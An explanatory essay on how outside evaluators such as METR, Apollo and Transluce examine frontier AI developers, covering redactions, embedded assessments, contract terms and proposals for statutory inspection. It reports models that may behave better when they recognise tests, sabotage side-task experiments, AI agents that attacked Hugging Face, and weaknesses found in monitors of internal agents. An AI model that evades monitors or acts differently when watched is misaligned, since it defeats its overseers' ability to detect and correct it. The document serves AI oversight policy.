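METR began its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 with the unredacted text, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Sabotage here means actions a model takes by itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it found significant problems in the reasoning. Its main objections were that Anthropic had not analysed deeply enough whether Opus 4.6 behaved better because it recognised tests, and that the main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was again a small staff survey. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

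The private answers eased some of METR's concerns and added to others. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, and that people had checked that these did not look worse than the rest. This and other details persuaded METR to downgrade one of its objections. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

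METR applied four tests to the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report. It asked how much the company had removed, whether the stated reason was right, whether the balance between the company's interests and the public's was reasonable, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report. It accepted the redactions overall, though it thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These tests apply only to text that the company wrote and then removed. METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have included the facts from its private answers in the report.

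Embedded assessments go further by giving outsiders on-site, employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment of a frontier developer. One METR employee tried to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. That is good evidence that even one skilled outsider can be useful, but it doesn't show much about the parts of the system that METR did not examine.

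The Hugging Face investigation was larger and more hurried. Reuters reported that OpenAI and the investigators first planned two days on site, which grew to six days over three visits. According to Charnock and colleagues, the main limits were that the investigators could not question the model involved, could not look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. People could estimate how often this happened by checking a random sample of the agents' summaries against the transcripts.

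OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. They also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were shaped by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An examiner with a legal right to return would have had less reason to worry about this.

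The terms of publication have varied a great deal between METR's projects, as the table shows.

| Project in 2026 | What METR could see | What it could tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 report | Unredacted report and private answers | Its view of each redaction |
| Pilot with four developers, February to March | Their most capable internal models, with the models' raw reasoning | Whether redactions mattered to its conclusions |
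| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, including a version without safeguards | A post that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |

The pilot in the second row involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes one sentence and reveals no confidential information. METR similarly disclosed OpenAI's power of approval at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers could take it into account.

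According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review the system, and the researchers found several new weaknesses. Their deep access produced useful findings for OpenAI, which received a 61-page report, but the public got only a summary and had little basis for judging the findings. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more open.

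### The September promises and the argument over terms

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum letter set out what such a promise should mean. Besides the rules on ownership and payment, it called for evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, private conversations with staff, and direct contact with the company's board. Companies should be able to redact findings only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They should not retaliate, for example with lawsuits, against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions.

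The letter also calls for companies to use several organisations and let them say where they disagree. This would help readers more than a single agreed report, because disagreements between competent teams show which parts of the evidence are weak.

On 22 September OpenAI published its own principles, which included time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The two documents agree that assessors should control their findings and that companies can protect sensitive information. But almost any sentence about how a model works could count as sensitive, so this agreement settled very little.

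Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two unnamed sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

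Anthropic confirmed that it could refuse to approve a new evaluator's report, and new evaluators have the least power to object. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but they do more harm in AI evaluation because the confidential information may be the evidence that a public judgement depends on.

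OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, all of whom had worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, blamed their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the organisations investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to CNBC, Balesni claimed that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and were worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. It disputed the two men's account and said it was finalising contracts with assessors.

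Both sides could be telling the truth, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator something the evaluator needed. Who was right depends on what the three shared, whether the investigation's terms covered it, and whether OpenAI enforces the rule equally against people who talk to others, none of which is public. Either way, employees who saw three colleagues dismissed now have a reason to say less to the next evaluator.

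### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives their tasks and some of the limits. Alignment means how far a model pursues the goals its developer intends, and reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for what it does.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
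| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer's intentions, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed claims, models and periods; employees whom OpenAI has authorised |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and, later, its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
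| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI offered "deep access" to models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needed. It also linked the evaluations to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo Research has the longest stated assignment, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create security risks or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI chooses. If anyone else approaches the team,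 Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI attests to it or the logs show it. If OpenAI declines and Apollo has no access to the logs, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers may never learn that the monitor was off. The rule does protect the public from unverified claims, but it would be fairer if OpenAI had to either confirm the engineer's statement or supply the records that contradict it.

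Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms unusually clearly. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its own report, subject to redactions, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on internal models.

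Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an outside check. Goodfire will use its own software to help OpenAI find faults in training, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. This may well make the models safer, but a team that writes mainly for its host's researchers is doing a different job from an auditor. METR's assessment is closer to an audit because METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

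Critics focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss problems. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what assessors can investigate. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms that Apollo and Transluce published support the objection.

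OpenAI has not yet given anyone employee-like access, so it has not kept the promise as Altman worded it. But it has allowed more scrutiny than any law required, from organisations with a record of criticising developers, and Apollo and Transluce are free to describe the limits on their access. Those limits could affect the results, and researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If that happens, "insufficient evidence" would be the right verdict, and much more useful than a reassuring summary of what Apollo could see.

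### What a statute could add to a contract

Under all these contracts, the developer decides what the examiner sees, and an examiner who complains risks not being invited back. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators the same access as employees doing similar work, and explain any refusal. A legislature could make this compulsory and enforce it with daily fines like those the FRONTIER Act proposes.

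On-site inspection is normal in other industries. Charnock and colleagues mention nuclear power, banking, meat production and medicine. US rules require nuclear plant operators to give resident inspectors the same access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. The rules also forbid operators to warn staff that an inspector has arrived. An AI body could make similar unannounced visits, for example to check whether a monitor is running when no inspection is expected.

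The law should also punish false statements to the body, particularly about the list of tests. A random sample cannot reveal records that are missing from the list, so the body has to rely partly on the person who vouches for the list. A senior executive could sign a statement that it is complete, with personal penalties for knowingly signing a false one. American bank examiners can already question a bank's officers under oath. The law should treat honest mistakes leniently if the company corrects them quickly. Otherwise, the company's lawyers will slow down every answer.

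Employees need separate protection. A statute could cancel any contract term that requires employees to get their company's permission before speaking to the body, and forbid companies to dismiss or otherwise punish them for speaking to it. If a company dismissed someone soon after such a conversation, it would have to show a tribunal that it had another reason. Under such a law, someone outside OpenAI could have examined the evidence about the October dismissals. The protection should cover conversations with the body, whose staff have a duty of confidence, but should not allow employees to give trade secrets to a rival.

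The body should report to the legislature at least once a year on which developers refused access, which recommendations remain open and how many redactions it accepted. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to take serious, unresolved concerns first to the developer's board and, as the system matures, to government. A legislative committee could receive the unredacted findings at the same time as the board, so that legislators as well as directors would know about a danger and could act on it.

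Courts can compel disclosure too. California sued OpenAI in November and alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit may eventually make internal records public, but it usually begins after something has gone wrong and covers only the issues in dispute.

### Trade secrets, security and dangerous details

Developers have good reasons to fear inspectors. An inspector who spends months inside a company may learn how it trains its models and later work for a competitor. A report on a faulty monitor could help an attacker evade it. A harder problem, described by Reuters' sources, is that information a company considers a trade secret is often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

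Some security measures are straightforward. In the July test of OpenAI's monitoring, the researchers used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Other measures have drawbacks. Reuters reported that companies were considering having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once. An observer is reasonable when evaluators are examining secret code, but would keep a nervous engineer from speaking freely in an interview. A ban on working for two developers would further limit the small pool of qualified people. The body could instead keep separate teams and compare their conclusions without sharing the companies' methods.

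The body can write up one set of findings at three levels of detail, so it does not have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The table uses the invented monitor again as an example and assumes that the body found a serious weakness.

| Level | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Everyone | The question, the sample, the verdict, the share of harmful actions the monitor missed, all refusals, and the number and importance of redactions |
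| Confidential annex | A committee of the legislature, the regulator and the developer's board | The kinds of action the monitor missed, the plan for fixing it, and any dispute over redactions |
| Secure file | Named examiners with security clearance, on the developer's premises | Logs, code and the exact way past the monitor |

METR's review of Opus 4.6 shows that a reviewer can publish a useful conclusion without revealing the confidential details behind it. Anthropic argued that the model was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, for the older model's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR, which had private information about the changes in scale and training, concluded that they were too large for strong reassurance. It published this conclusion without the figures, so readers learned that one of Anthropic's arguments was weaker than it looked, with very little revealed to competitors.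 Anthropic could have taken the same approach with the private version of its later risk report, by telling the public how uncertain its estimate was without publishing the indicators behind it.

The body, not the developer, should decide what to withhold from the public report. The developer would propose redactions with reasons, and the body would assess them using tests like METR's four. If they disagreed, a judge could rule within a few days while the body published everything else. The public version should always state the verdict and whether the missing material would change a reader's view of it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), similarly argues for common disclosure rules, because results are easier to compare when all evaluators disclose the same kinds of information.

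Secrecy about a weakness should also have an end date. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the company 90 days to fix them before publishing. An AI body could set a shorter period for a monitor already in use, then test the repair itself. METR and Redwood had not tested the repair when they published their summary. After a successful test, the body could move much of the secure file into the public report, because that material would no longer be dangerous. Instructions for making a pathogen would stay secret, because no software update makes them harmless.

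Readers would still have to trust the body about whatever remained hidden. A second team with clearance could check a random share of the secret findings each year and publish how often it disagreed. Secret material could also leak, as the OBR's Budget forecast did, so the body should copy as little as possible from the developer's premises and give the legislature's committee explanations instead of code.
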